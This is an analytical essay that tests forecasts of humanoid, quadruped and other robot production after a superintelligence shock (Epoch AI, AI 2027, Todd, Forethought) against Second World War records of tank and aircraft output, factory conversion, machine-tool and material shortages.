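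The tank baseline of 2.57x is harder to interpret, but it probably reflects the early part of the same build-up, measured from almost nothing. There was no settled peacetime market for tanks. American factories built only 35 between 1918 and 1933, according to *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9*, and no two were the same model. If output grew 2.57x a year up to the 331 tanks counted for 1940, it would have been about 130 in 1939 and 50 in 1938. Rearmament had also begun. Crawford and Cook note that in June 1938 Congress funded "educational orders", small contracts that gave manufacturers practice in making military goods. With a flat baseline, like the one for synthetic rubber, the acceleration ratio for tanks would be 4.47 instead of 1.74.

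Dating the shock later has the opposite effect, lowering the acceleration ratio. Crawford and Cook value all War Department deliveries at $390 million in the third quarter of 1940 and $1,735 million in the last quarter of 1941, an annual growth rate of 3.3x before the country was fully at war. Deliveries grew 3.9x over the next four quarters. Taking Pearl Harbor as the start of the shock therefore gives a ratio of only 1.2.

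The middle of 1940 is the most defensible starting date. As late as April, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the House of Representatives seemed ready to cut the War Department's budget request by 9.5%. Germany attacked France in May, and in June Congress approved money to speed up production. The reconstructed tank figures are consistent with that date. Still, the ratio for one product in one country can be 1.7 or 4.5 depending on whether early rearmament counts as normal growth. The Soviet baseline has the same problem, because the Soviet Union had been rearming quickly since 1936.

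The appropriate version depends on the type of robot. Humanoid makers are already expanding fast from a small base because they expect demand, as American tank makers were in 1940, so a ratio measured from partway through a build-up is a reasonable match. Robotic arms are an established product with slow sales growth, so the shell case is a closer match for them.

### How fast humanoid production is already growing

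In Denain and Rivière's scenario, the doubling time for humanoid output lengthens from six months to about nine by the end of 2027, when factories are making roughly 200,000 a year. Doubling every nine months is growth of 2.52x a year, so three more years at that rate, without a shock, would multiply output by 16, to 3.2 million a year. Ratios of 1.4 and 2.2 raise the annual multiplier to 3.5x and 5.5x, which gives 8.8 million and 34 million, or 10 to 30 million in round numbers.

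The existing trend multiplies output by 16 over the three years, and the shock multiplies it by a further 2.7 at the low end and 10.6 at the high end. The low estimate therefore depends much more on the trend than on the wartime evidence. If Epoch AI had kept the six-month doubling time, annual output would pass 16 million robots in 2030 without any shock, which is already within its estimated range with a shock.

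Figures for 2026 so far support the starting point. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts shipments at about 19,100 in the first half of the year, up from 5,100 a year earlier. This is 3.7x growth, or a doubling time of just over six months. Research firms' counts differ depending on what they include. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* (2026) reports Counterpoint's total of over 22,000. For 2025, Fortune (2026) cites Omdia's estimate of more than 13,000 shipped, somewhat below Denain and Rivière's estimate of 16,000 produced. TechNode gives a projection of 60,000 for all of 2026. If output then grew 2.5x, it would reach 150,000 in 2027 and pass an annual rate of 200,000 before the end of that year.

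The same figures weaken one reason for distrusting the current trend, which is that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier. "Commercial" may include many robots used for display and entertainment, so the share doing productive work could be much smaller.

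Market forecasters nevertheless expect growth to slow more sharply than it does in the scenario. The projection in TechNode reaches 500,000 humanoids a year by 2030, which is growth of 1.7x a year from 60,000 in 2026. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts over 510,000 by 2030, with annual growth of nearly 95%, or 1.95x. Neither forecast includes a sudden leap in what the robots can do, but both matter for the baseline, because the acceleration ratio multiplies the growth expected without a shock. If humanoid production reaches 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 and its underlying growth is then 1.95x instead of 2.52x, the ratios of 1.4 and 2.2 lead to 4 million and 16 million a year by the end of 2030. That is half the estimate based on 2.52x growth, with the same wartime evidence.

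Scale is another reason to expect slower growth. Denain and Rivière point out that it is easier to double output from a few hundred units than from 500,000. American tanks are their only case with baseline growth as fast as they assume for humanoids (2.57x against 2.52x), but tank production took off from 331 units, while humanoid production would take off from 200,000.

### Factories and gear reducers

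The second estimate starts with the time needed to build factories. In China a new plant takes 6 to 9 months at best and usually 10 to 12, while in most Western countries it takes two years or more. Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production of cars 8 months after groundbreaking. Until new plants open, output cannot rise much faster than it was already rising. Denain and Rivière therefore assume that much of 2028 is spent building factories, which leaves about two years of full-speed growth before the end of 2030.

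Epoch AI bases its estimate of the floor space needed on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant where the American firm Agility intends to make 10,000 humanoids a year. Epoch discounts that target to 6,000, or about 0.09 robots per square foot, close to a car factory's 0.1 vehicles per square foot. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would need around 110 million square feet, equal to about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take some 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000.

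An expansion of this size has a wartime precedent: American aircraft, engine and propeller plants added about 90 million square feet in the two years to January 1943. The assumption about output per square foot is weaker. RoboFab currently makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, and even the discounted target is 12 to 40 times that. The similarity to car plants makes the target believable for a mature production line, but manufacturers would have to reach that efficiency while opening many new plants at once.

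Parts, especially high-precision reducers, are the tighter constraint. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for turning force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 of them. In the design that Denain and Rivière use, six are planetary gearboxes, which carry the load in joints such as the thighs, and four are cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary gearboxes and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Each supply would be enough for 500,000 humanoids if all of it went to them.

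Without a shock, Epoch AI expects reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. After a shock, it considers a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. The larger estimates in this second method therefore depend on an assumption about how fast an industry can grow, as the historical method does, so the calculation is not a fully independent check on the historical range. Over the three years after the shock, a 10- to 30-fold increase means growth of 2.2x to 3.1x a year, while American fighter output grew by an average of 2.4x a year in the official series. Reducer production may well be easier to expand than fighter production was, because reducers need neither clean rooms nor tolerances below a micrometre, and Chinese suppliers are already investing heavily.

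The estimates for quadrupeds and humanoids also conflict, because both robots use planetary gearboxes. Current gearbox output would supply 750,000 quadrupeds, which implies four gearboxes per machine. The central estimate of 8 to 15 million quadrupeds a year at the end of 2030 would therefore require 32 to 60 million gearboxes, and 5 to 10 million humanoids would require another 30 to 60 million. Together they would need 21 to 40 times today's output. Denain and Rivière allow for 30-fold growth in reducer production, which is too little for both robots to reach the top of their ranges. Robot makers could avoid part of this shortfall by designing quadrupeds that use other types of reducer.

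Dexterous hands would use up the supply of reducers faster. Tesla's current Optimus robot has roughly 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and if most manufacturers did the same, the number of reducers needed per robot could triple or more. But warehouse work and light manufacturing do not need such hands, and better software has often let simple grippers do precise work.

Several other parts would run short once output reached the millions. The world now makes enough torque sensors and high-resolution encoders for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and enough planetary roller screws for 1.5 million. These estimates are uncertain and probably too low, because manufacturers publish little about their output. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are plentiful enough not to limit production.

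Denain and Rivière conclude that producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable. They consider 5 to 10 million a year plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on schedule. Producing more than 15 million a year would require unusual luck and probably humanoids with simple hands.

### The humanoid scenario recalculated

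Every row below starts from 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027.

| Method | Humanoids a year at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| No shock, doubling every nine months | 3.2 million |
| Multiplier × 1.4–2.2 for three years | 9–34 million |
| One year on trend, then multiplier × 1.4–2.2 for two years | 6–15 million |
| Multiplier × 1.4–2.2, on underlying growth of 1.95x | 4–16 million |
| Doubling time ÷ 1.4–2.2 | 10–89 million |
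| Doubling time ÷ 1.6–4.6 | 16 million–72 billion |
| Growth of Soviet tanks, 1.91x | 1.4 million |
| Growth of US fighters, 2.8x | 4.4 million |
| Growth of US tanks, 4.47x | 18 million |
| Factory and reducer estimate | 5–10 million |

Most of the gap between the two published estimates comes from the delay before growth speeds up. The historical range of 10 to 30 million is based on faster growth starting on the day of the shock. If output stays on its old trend through 2028, during factory construction, and accelerates only for the last two years, the range falls to 6 to 15 million. That overlaps most of the range estimated from factories and reducers, so the disagreement over humanoids is smaller than it first appears.

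The logarithmic results show that it is unsafe to apply the fighters' shorter doubling time to a product whose output is already growing quickly. Their upper end, 72 billion robots a year, is several for every person alive. Using the wartime multipliers directly causes the opposite problem, because the Soviet tank rate would leave the world with fewer humanoids than it would have had without the shock. Multiplying by the acceleration ratio after a year's delay is the best of the historical methods, because it allows for construction time and doesn't produce absurd results for either slow or fast products.

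The two estimates are further apart for quadrupeds. Starting from 500,000 a year, the acceleration ratio gives 15 to 60 million by the end of 2030, while the estimate based on factories and parts is 8 to 15 million, with 20 million near the upper limit. A year's delay lowers the first range to about 12 to 29 million, so more of the difference must come from shortages of reducers. Drone production needs fewer specialised plants and can increase sooner. Denain and Rivière think 100 to 200 million drones a year is achievable and 300 to 500 million is ambitious but physically possible.

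### Human managers and human labour

All these figures assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. Denain and Rivière do not model superintelligent AI directing it, and they mostly set aside the possibility of robots building more robots. Capable humanoids could shorten the timetable by helping to build factories and make components, but only after manufacturers had built many of them. This effect might still be modest by the end of 2030, since most of the humanoids in the scenario would be less than a year old.

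Money is not a limit in the scenario, and the published component ceilings do not cover raw materials. In *Princeton Study Maps Raw Material Risks as Drone and Robot Output Scales*, Oxford (2026) reports on research that considered increases of up to 100 times in humanoid and quadruped output by the late 2030s and found a risk of shortages in a handful of critical materials. Measured from 2025 production, a 100-fold increase would be 1.6 million humanoids a year, about the bottom of the range that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable by 2030. Ten million a year would be a 600-fold increase in half the time.

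Better management could shorten the months spent fitting out a plant and training its staff, and it might raise the output of existing reducer lines. But each humanoid would still need six planetary gearboxes unless engineers, human or AI, redesigned the robot.

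## Factory conversion in AI 2027 and the estimates that preceded it

In *AI 2027*, superintelligent AI directs the expansion of robot production and converts existing factories. Output reaches a million robots a month about a year after superintelligence arrives. The scenario followed an exchange between Benjamin Todd and Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, about Todd's January 2025 estimate of how many robots the world's car plants could make.

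### A billion robots by weight

Todd measures the car industry's capacity in kilograms. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at about 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total. That is the weight of 1.7 billion humanoid robots at 80 kg each. Todd assumes that half of this capacity could be converted to making robots, which gives about 840 million a year, and rounds up to a billion.

This calculation gives the output of a fully converted industry but not the time needed to convert it. Todd's estimate of "perhaps in under five years" comes from the wartime precedent alone.

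Carmakers would stop making cars only for a very profitable product, so the estimate also depends on price. Todd assumes that costs fall 20% with each doubling of output, as they did for solar power. A thousandfold increase in output is about ten doublings, which would cut the price of a $100,000 robot to about $10,000. Because a humanoid contains a tenth of the material in a car, the price might eventually fall to $2,000. The robot would then cost less than a dollar an hour to run, and Todd expects demand to quickly reach a billion robots a year.

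Without converting car plants, Todd estimates that going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled annually, as Tesla's car output did in many years. At 30% annual growth, Todd's lower bound, it would take 44 years. Todd then guesses that superintelligent help could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than any on record. That would shorten the five-year conversion to between 6 and 30 months, and the 17-year route to between 20 months and eight and a half years.

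### Kokotajlo's reading of the aircraft record

In his reply, Kokotajlo first imagined the Second World War happening again in a world without superintelligence, where everyone believes humanoid robots will win it. After a brief look at the data, he judged that combat aircraft output had grown tenfold in one to two years early in the actual war, then roughly doubled each year. He inferred that robot output might grow tenfold a year, and suggested it could rise from 10,000 robots a year to a billion a year in five years.

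Kokotajlo's own reading of the record gives a far smaller number. Tenfold growth in the first year followed by four annual doublings takes output from 10,000 to 1.6 million. If the tenfold rise takes two years, only three doublings remain and output reaches 800,000. He wrote that the tenfold pace might last "a couple years", but two years at that pace followed by three doublings still give only 8 million.

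| Growth from 10,000 robots a year | Output after five years |
|---|---|
| Tenfold in two years, then doubling yearly | 800,000 |
| Tenfold in one year, then doubling yearly | 1.6 million |
| Tenfold a year for two years, then doubling yearly | 8 million |
| Tenfold a year throughout | 1 billion |
| As US military aircraft by number, 1940–44 (2x a year) | 320,000 |
| As US military aircraft by weight, 1940–44 (2.6x a year) | 1.2 million |

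The last two rows use totals from *The Production Record*, another chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces. It reports that the number of military planes grew nearly 16-fold between 1940 and 1944, and their total weight 45-fold. Kokotajlo's early tenfold rise is a little high, since fighter output rose 6.4-fold in the two years after 1940 and 14-fold in three. Still, growth by weight gives a figure within the range of 0.8 to 1.6 million that his reading implies.

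Todd objected that the war economy had not quite managed tenfold growth for five years. This understates the gap, because the billion is 600 to 1,250 times what the record supports. Todd otherwise roughly agreed about the human-run case. He thought early profit margins of 90% to 99% would give manufacturers a huge incentive, though wartime incentives and coordination were probably stronger.

Kokotajlo then added superintelligence, imagining an AI that studied two decades of data from companies such as Tesla and Boston Dynamics and within a week produced a plan for refitting existing factories. Carrying out the plan would take six months and bring output to about a million robots a year. He guessed that output would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence, compressing his five-year human timetable into one year. Todd agreed that a further fivefold speed-up sounded plausible.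 Neither revisited the human timetable, so the faster scenario kept its figure of a billion. If they had applied the same speed-up to the actual record, the result would have been about a million robots a year.

### The robot economy in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, puts production at a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. This is about one-eightieth of what Kokotajlo had earlier suggested for the same point after superintelligence.

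In AI 2027, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI acts as central planner and governments waive red tape. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Displaced workers move in for high pay, and the AI directs them in every detail of construction through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. In an appendix on how fast a robot economy could double, Kokotajlo and colleagues start with the wartime conversion of car factories to planes and tanks and imagine "something similar, except faster". Converted factories mass-produce robots, which help to build better factories, which make better robots. In a footnote, they say that conversion in the story goes about five times faster. They call this a reasonable guess for a million superintelligences, allowing for bottlenecks, but say they are very uncertain.

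AI 2027 uses a different argument for growth after the factory conversion. Tesla's Shanghai plant has 4.5 million square feet of floor space. If it weighed as much per square foot as the Empire State Building, it would weigh about 600,000 tons, and it produces 1.5 million tons of cars a year. A factory can therefore produce its own weight in well under a year, and AI 2027 suggests that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself about as fast. The comparison leaves out the mines, smelters, power stations and parts suppliers behind each car, which a self-sufficient economy would also have to reproduce.

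AI 2027 puts the zones' doubling time at about a year if they were fully autonomous, and at less than that while they can still buy or dismantle what the human economy has already built. American fighter production grew faster than one doubling a year during the war. The surge of 2028 therefore depends on taking over existing factories and supplies. Economic models of an industrial explosion also try to measure how much this speeds up growth.

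### What "five times faster" means

The appendix gives neither a wartime growth rate nor a starting level of robot output, so a reader has to supply both to test the claim. The table uses Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.8x a year for fighters and its projection of 200,000 humanoid robots a year at the end of 2027.

| Meaning of "five times faster" | Annual multiplier | Doubling time | Robots a year at the end of 2028 |
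|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 2.8x | 8 months | 560,000 |
| Five times the percentage growth (180% becomes 900%) | 10x | 3.6 months | 2 million |
| Five times the multiplier | 14x | 3.2 months | 2.8 million |
| Five wartime years in one | 172x | 1.6 months | 34 million |

AI 2027 is almost certainly referring to compressed time, because the footnote is about the speed of a process and Kokotajlo's earlier comment turned five years into one. Fitting five years of growth into one raises the annual multiplier of 2.8 to the fifth power, which gives 172.

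Growing from 200,000 to 12 million in one year is a 60-fold increase, equal to about four years of wartime growth at the fighter rate. The scenario's figure is therefore slightly below what its stated assumption allows. It also fits Kokotajlo's reading of the aircraft record better than his own figure of a billion did. On that reading, output grows 80- to 160-fold over five wartime years, so five such years compressed into 2028 would reach 12 million from a base of 75,000 to 150,000. Scott Alexander's version, which compresses three wartime years into one, implies only 4.4 million robots a year.

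Most of the 172-fold growth comes from the speed-up. One year at the wartime rate contributes a factor of 2.8, and the other four compressed years contribute a factor of 61. The next table varies both inputs. The lower wartime rate is the 2.1x average for aircraft at fixed cost from 1941 to 1944, and the speed-ups cover Todd's range of 2 to 10.

| Speed-up | Robots a year at the end of 2028, at 2.1x | At 2.8x |
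|---|---|---|
| None | 420,000 | 560,000 |
| 2 times | 880,000 | 1.6 million |
| 5 times | 8 million | 34 million |
| 10 times | 330 million | 5.9 billion |

With a fivefold speed-up, switching between the two wartime rates changes the forecast by a factor of four. At the fighter rate, varying the speed-up across Todd's range changes it by a factor of almost 4,000. Establishing from better historical data whether aircraft output grew 2.1x or 2.8x a year would therefore do little to narrow the forecast.

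The number also depends on what counts as a robot. Kokotajlo has since said that the package would include factory robots, autonomous vehicles, and mining and construction robots as well as humanoids. Denain and Rivière put 2025 output at 570,000 robotic arms and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them robot vacuums. Twelve million machines a year is 21 times that output of arms and about a third of that output of wheeled robots. The claim is ambitious only if most of the machines can do the work of a person or of heavy equipment.

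### Where the factor of five comes from

Kokotajlo explained the guess in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The team started from how quickly economies had changed when political will was strong, as in the Second World War, and assumed that superintelligent managers would go faster. He said they had no data on how much faster, and argued from the range of human ability. If Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, then those industrialists have not reached a natural limit. A superintelligence should be at least twice as fast again. That makes a factor of four, and the team guessed about five.

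The argument is reasonable evidence that some speed-up is possible, but it doesn't show how large the speed-up could be. Kokotajlo's example is SpaceX, which has moved several times faster than its rivals. Rocket companies spend much of their time on design and testing, where talent matters a great deal, while a factory that is changing products may spend months waiting for tools and parts. The wartime baseline also already includes exceptional managers. William Knudsen, who led the production effort until January 1942, had been president of General Motors. If managers like Knudsen were comparable to Musk, the argument supports a factor of two.

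The interviewer objected that regulation and other ordinary obstacles would slow everything down. Kokotajlo agreed that they would slow it "enormously" and said this was why the build-up takes a whole year in the scenario. He added that wartime planners had faced the same obstacles, so the historical pace already reflects them, and that a superintelligence should also overcome them faster.

That reply works only if every delay shrinks in proportion. If a tenth of the conversion time cannot be shortened, managers would have to do everything else nine times faster to finish in a fifth of the time. If a fifth cannot be shortened, they could not finish that quickly however fast they did the rest. The case for a factor of five therefore depends on what held up wartime factories and how much of the delay better management could have removed.

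### What the car companies converted

The car industry's wartime "conversion" only partly involved converting existing plants. Car companies converted some plants, chiefly to make jeeps and trucks, which resemble cars, and parts for tanks and aircraft. For larger products, such as bombers, they mostly moved into new buildings. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek 2026), a history of the conversion, reports that the plan as of October 1941 was for 62% of the car companies' defence work to take place in new plants paid for by the government and 38% in converted ones.

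Contemporary estimates of how much car-making capacity could adapt to war work ranged from 15% to 50%, with the industry's own at the low end. Tanks needed a different factory layout and many more machine tools than cars, and large equipment needed big reinforced buildings that few carmakers had. But the companies also had a motive to give low estimates, because car sales were recovering from the Depression. A Senate committee noted that they changed their minds about whether their plants could adapt only once government limits had made car production impossible. The 62% may therefore overstate how much new building was technically necessary.

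The car industry converted quickly once the government forced it to. In January 1942 the War Production Board ordered companies to stop making passenger cars once they had filled that month's quotas. By July, about 95% of the industry was working on defence. This is the best evidence in the record that conversion could take months instead of years, but it followed 18 months of preparation, and the 95% figure measures what companies were working on, not what they delivered.

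Machine tools took longer. Ford had to design 8,128 new ones just to make aircraft engines. Chrysler needed more than 7,000 for the same purpose, and its Chicago plant had only three-quarters of them by late 1943. Most of the country's tools came from about 200 firms that averaged fewer than 100 employees, and delivery took 6 to 12 months. Manufacturers often ordered tools late because they settled the main contract first. Some hoarded tools that other plants needed.

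The car companies helped most through their engineers, who redesigned weapons for mass production, and their networks of suppliers. By July 1943 more than 22,000 firms were taking part in the industry's defence contracts. This complicates the analogy, because a superintelligence would bring its own engineering talent and would use the carmakers mainly for their buildings, machines and workers. The wartime companies had to replace large parts of their buildings and machines.

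### Willow Run's slow start

Willow Run, the usual symbol of conversion, was a new factory. Ford planned a complete assembly line for B-24 bombers there from the beginning, and according to *The Production Record*, Ford started production later than most other airframe makers. Its engineers had trouble adapting car-making methods to aircraft and needed more help from the aircraft industry than they had expected.

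The plant finished its first bomber in September 1942. SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2* reports 56 complete aircraft that year and 37 in January 1943, and attributes the delays to both the government's constant design changes and Ford's methods. Wanek counts 372 changes to the initial B-24 design, which took Ford 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. A new nose turret in 1943 required another 208,000 hours of retooling.

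Output then rose very fast. By March 1944, the factory was completing a bomber every 63 minutes, according to The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* describes a later plan for 650 a month, or one every 45 minutes. On the same working hours, one every 63 minutes is about 460 a month, so production had grown roughly 12-fold in 14 months, doubling in less than four months. The plan for 650 was never carried out because the government cut its order as the war's focus shifted towards Japan.

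Kokotajlo's figure of tenfold growth in one to two years fits Willow Run reasonably well after January 1943, but it fits the whole project poorly. The plant reached a rate of one bomber an hour three years after the government's request, and it finished no aircraft for about the first half of that time. If the project had run five times faster, it would have taken about seven months, with no output for the first three or four.

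Design changes may be a bigger problem for the factories in *AI 2027* than they were for Ford. In the scenario, each generation of factories makes more sophisticated robots than the last, whereas wartime manufacturers reached high volumes by keeping designs fixed. Ford built B-24s in fixed batches and introduced changes only between them. To keep assembly lines running, the Army Air Forces sent finished planes to separate modification centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. A superintelligence could redesign a robot much faster than Ford's engineers could redesign a bomber, but someone would still have to change the factory's tools to build the new design.

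### Management or materials

Wartime officials disagreed about whether management or supplies limited aircraft production. The answer affects how much a superintelligence could add to output. In March 1943 Charles E. Wilson, who chaired the Aircraft Production Board, blamed a lag in output mainly on poor management, while the Army Air Forces blamed shortages of materials. *The Production Record* reports evidence for both explanations.

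Managers were scarce. The five leading airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. One study the chapter cites found that the time companies took to expand their management was among the main limits on the speed of the whole programme. Unskilled workers were easier to find, since assembly lines had broken the work into simple tasks, but plants remained short of skilled workers to supervise them. The scenario's reasoning is strongest here, because an AI that could coach every worker through a phone would remove much of this constraint.

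Manufacturers also faced shortages of tools and metal. At some point between 1940 and 1943, almost every major aircraft manufacturer named machine tools as its chief problem. A plant in Omaha that should have been fully equipped by January 1942 had half its tools. In March 1942 a senior War Department official reported that Ford could double its daily output of one large aircraft engine if it could get the aluminium.

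Some of these shortages were partly failures of planning. Officials had underestimated how much aluminium the aircraft programme would need, and companies hoarded it. After the government began allocating metals centrally in the second quarter of 1943, and manufacturers improved their methods of shaping aluminium, the shortage soon limited production only in isolated cases. A better planner would have ordered the smelters and tools earlier and allocated them better. But by the time the shortage eased, government and industry had spent more than two years building aluminium capacity, whereas *AI 2027* allows one year for the whole conversion.

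The record supports a speed-up from better management, perhaps a large one, but gives no reason to choose a factor of five over two or three. It also suggests that the speed-up would be smallest in the industries that supply tools and components.

### Are robots closer to cars than bombers were?

A participant in the discussion of Todd's post suggested that converting a car factory to make advanced robots today might be a much bigger step than converting one to make combat aircraft was in the 1940s. Kokotajlo thought the step was small. He pointed out that Tesla makes both cars and humanoids, and that both contain batteries, motors, chips and sensors. He thought making humanoids would not require clean rooms, exotic materials or the giant press that casts large sections of a car's body, which is one of the most expensive machines in a modern car plant. He had in mind a minimal robot for factory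 and construction work, which might be slow, wear out after a year and need frequent charging.

Others objected to Todd's use of weight, arguing that an 80 kg humanoid has more motors and joints than a whole car, so each kilogram takes more machine time. Todd accepted that a further factor of two for this would be reasonable, but noted that it would hardly matter in an order-of-magnitude estimate.

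An estimate based on floor space suggests a larger correction. At Epoch AI's figures of about 0.09 humanoids and 0.1 cars per square foot a year, the floor space that now produces 90 million cars a year would produce about 80 million humanoids, a tenth of Todd's figure. That is roughly one humanoid for each car given up, whereas Todd's method implies nine. The true ratio could well be higher than one, because a humanoid is much smaller than a car, but a billion humanoids a year from existing plants looks too high.

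The scenario's 12 million robots a year is consistent with the wartime estimates. It would need about 130 million square feet, or 15% of the world's car-making floor space, which matches the lowest of those estimates for how much capacity could convert. Modern retooling times also support the scenario. Denain and Rivière report that an American car plant can retool in 6 to 10 months, and that Ford's 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant switched from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10. Those plants were still making cars, so a switch to robots would probably take longer, but human managers already retool plants at close to the speed the scenario needs.

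Parts supply is a harder test, because car plants assemble components that other firms make. Twelve million humanoids would require 24 times the current output of precision reducers. Epoch AI considers a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible over three years, but *AI 2027* allows only one year. A billion humanoids would require 2,000 times the current output.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that critics had proposed particular minerals as bottlenecks and that none he looked into came close to changing the story. This seems right for lithium at the scenario's scale. Todd relayed a suggestion that a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's lithium production, and by the same ratio 12 million would need about an eighth of that production. Reducers are a better candidate for a bottleneck, though a superintelligence might design robots that use fewer, and most of the machines in the scenario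 might not be humanoids.

### Whether the authors have revised the claim

The authors have changed their forecast of when AI will automate coding, but they do not appear to have withdrawn the fivefold figure. Kokotajlo repeated and defended it in the interview with 80,000 Hours, after his median date for human-level AI had moved to 2029. He also described plans for a new scenario, set around 2030, that would reflect what the team had learned. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. The change came largely from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research before that point, which does not affect how fast a factory can convert.

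A later start would nevertheless make the robot forecast easier to meet. If superintelligence arrived at the end of 2030 and humanoid output had kept doubling every nine months, factories would already be making 3.2 million a year. Reaching a million a month within the next year would then require 3.75-fold growth, less than the average annual growth in American tank production from 1940 to 1943. If output had reached only about 500,000 a year, as market forecasters expect, the same target would require 24-fold growth, and the scenario would still depend on a speed-up of about three times the wartime pace.

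## Industrial-explosion models and the wartime cross-check

Todd and *AI 2027* start from a historical pace and guess how much superintelligence would speed it up. Models of an industrial explosion instead start from how much new capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) existing capital can produce in a year. They then calculate how fast the total would grow if robots did all the work and their owners reinvested most of the output. *AI 2027* uses a rough version of the same idea when it compares the weight of a car plant with the weight of its yearly output.

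### Forethought's one-time gain

Forethought's note, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, begins with a stage when robots can't yet replace manual workers, so AI directs the workers, using phones and cameras to follow what each one does. Forethought expects this to produce a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. The estimate multiplies three guesses: workers become about twice as productive, better management triples what firms produce, and the number of manual workers doubles because AI has taken over desk jobs. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

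The first two guesses are based on the gap between average and outstanding performers. In the studies Forethought cites, workers three standard deviations above the mean produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker, and firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. The estimate therefore assumes that AI could make ordinary workers and firms nearly as productive as the best.

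Forethought's factor of three for firms looks too high. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a factory at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average one. Only about a third of the spread comes from things AI could plausibly improve, such as management and workers' education. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error. On those figures, those improvements would raise an average factory's output by about 15%, whereas Forethought assumes 200%.

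Forethought thinks the tenfold gain could arrive within a few years. If it took three years, all physical output would have to grow about 2.15x a year. American aircraft production grew at about that rate from 1941 to 1944, but total American output grew only 1.07x a year.

Some commenters thought the gain could be larger. One argued that the best workers may be many times better than average, which a bell curve would not capture. Another pointed out that productivity differs far more between countries than within one industry in one country. Forethought accepted the second point and said its figures suited the United States better than poorer countries.

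### Two estimates of a one-year doubling

Once robots can do all physical work, the number of robots and other machines can grow without more human workers. Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways, and both give about a year.

Forethought puts more weight on a comparison between the value of factories' physical capital and the value they add each year. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would take about two years to add as much value as that capital is worth. Forethought's note mistakenly gives both amounts in billions and inverts the fraction in its summary table, but neither error affects the result. Forethought then shortens the two years to one or less, mainly by assuming that AI management would make factories 2 to 4 times as productive. It treats the other corrections as small or offsetting.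 Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and wages make up roughly half of production costs, but automated factories could run day and night.

Two years is strictly a payback time. If manufacturers put each new machine to work immediately, their capital would grow at a continuous rate of 48% a year and double in 1.4 years. If wear reduced the equipment's value by 8% a year, the doubling time would rise to about 1.7 years.

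The assumed productivity gain is the weakest step. It is a reduced version of the sixfold gain from better workers and firms, and without it the estimate stays between one and a half and two years. The calculation also leaves out the power stations and mines that supply the factories, some of which need much more capital for each dollar of output. And manufacturers' value added includes food and medicines, which are not used to build factories.

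The other estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would do the work of six such workers, because it would work three times the hours and be twice as productive per hour. It would therefore earn $240,000 a year, and at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months.

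Forethought lengthens the five-month doubling time because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If owners normally spread that cost over ten years, each year's robots would have to cover ten times the usual factory cost when the robot population doubles in one year, or five times when it doubles in two. A robot would earn $480,000 in two years, 4.8 times its price (Forethought says six times). That would cover the higher factory cost because the factory accounts for only part of the price. Doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks. Forethought settles on one to two years, then shortens this to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's cost.

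This calculation mostly measures how profitable the first robots would be. The $240,000 depends on what human labour costs today, and the owner still has to find someone who can supply more machines and metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows how little the payback time affects growth. It assumes a $30,000 robot that pays for itself in six weeks, yet the economy in its model takes over a year to double at present working hours. Making labour free shortens the doubling time by only about a month.

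Both estimates assume that owners reinvest everything. Replying to a commenter, Forethought noted that about 20% of output is reinvested today, and that robots would take five times as long to double at that rate. Forethought also gives two different initial doubling times, around a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

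### Mines, solar panels and later acceleration

One critic of the note thought raw materials would make any such doubling time irrelevant. A new mine typically needs more than ten years of exploration and study, 1.8 years of planning and permits, and 2.6 years of construction. Forethought replied that its ratio of capital to output implicitly covers the cost of resources, and that a three-year construction time doesn't limit the economy to one doubling every three years. Robots could double annually while their owners built eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle. That works if planners start the mines three years early, when the economy is an eighth of the size it will be when they open. Mining is a small enough part of the economy to make this possible, but the first cycle would still be slow.

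Another commenter argued that solar power sets a hard limit, because a panel takes one to four years to generate the energy needed to make another. If all the energy went into new panels, compounding would shorten the doubling time to about eight months for a one-year payback and just under three years for a four-year payback. But factories would need some of that energy for other things, and storage would add to the cost.

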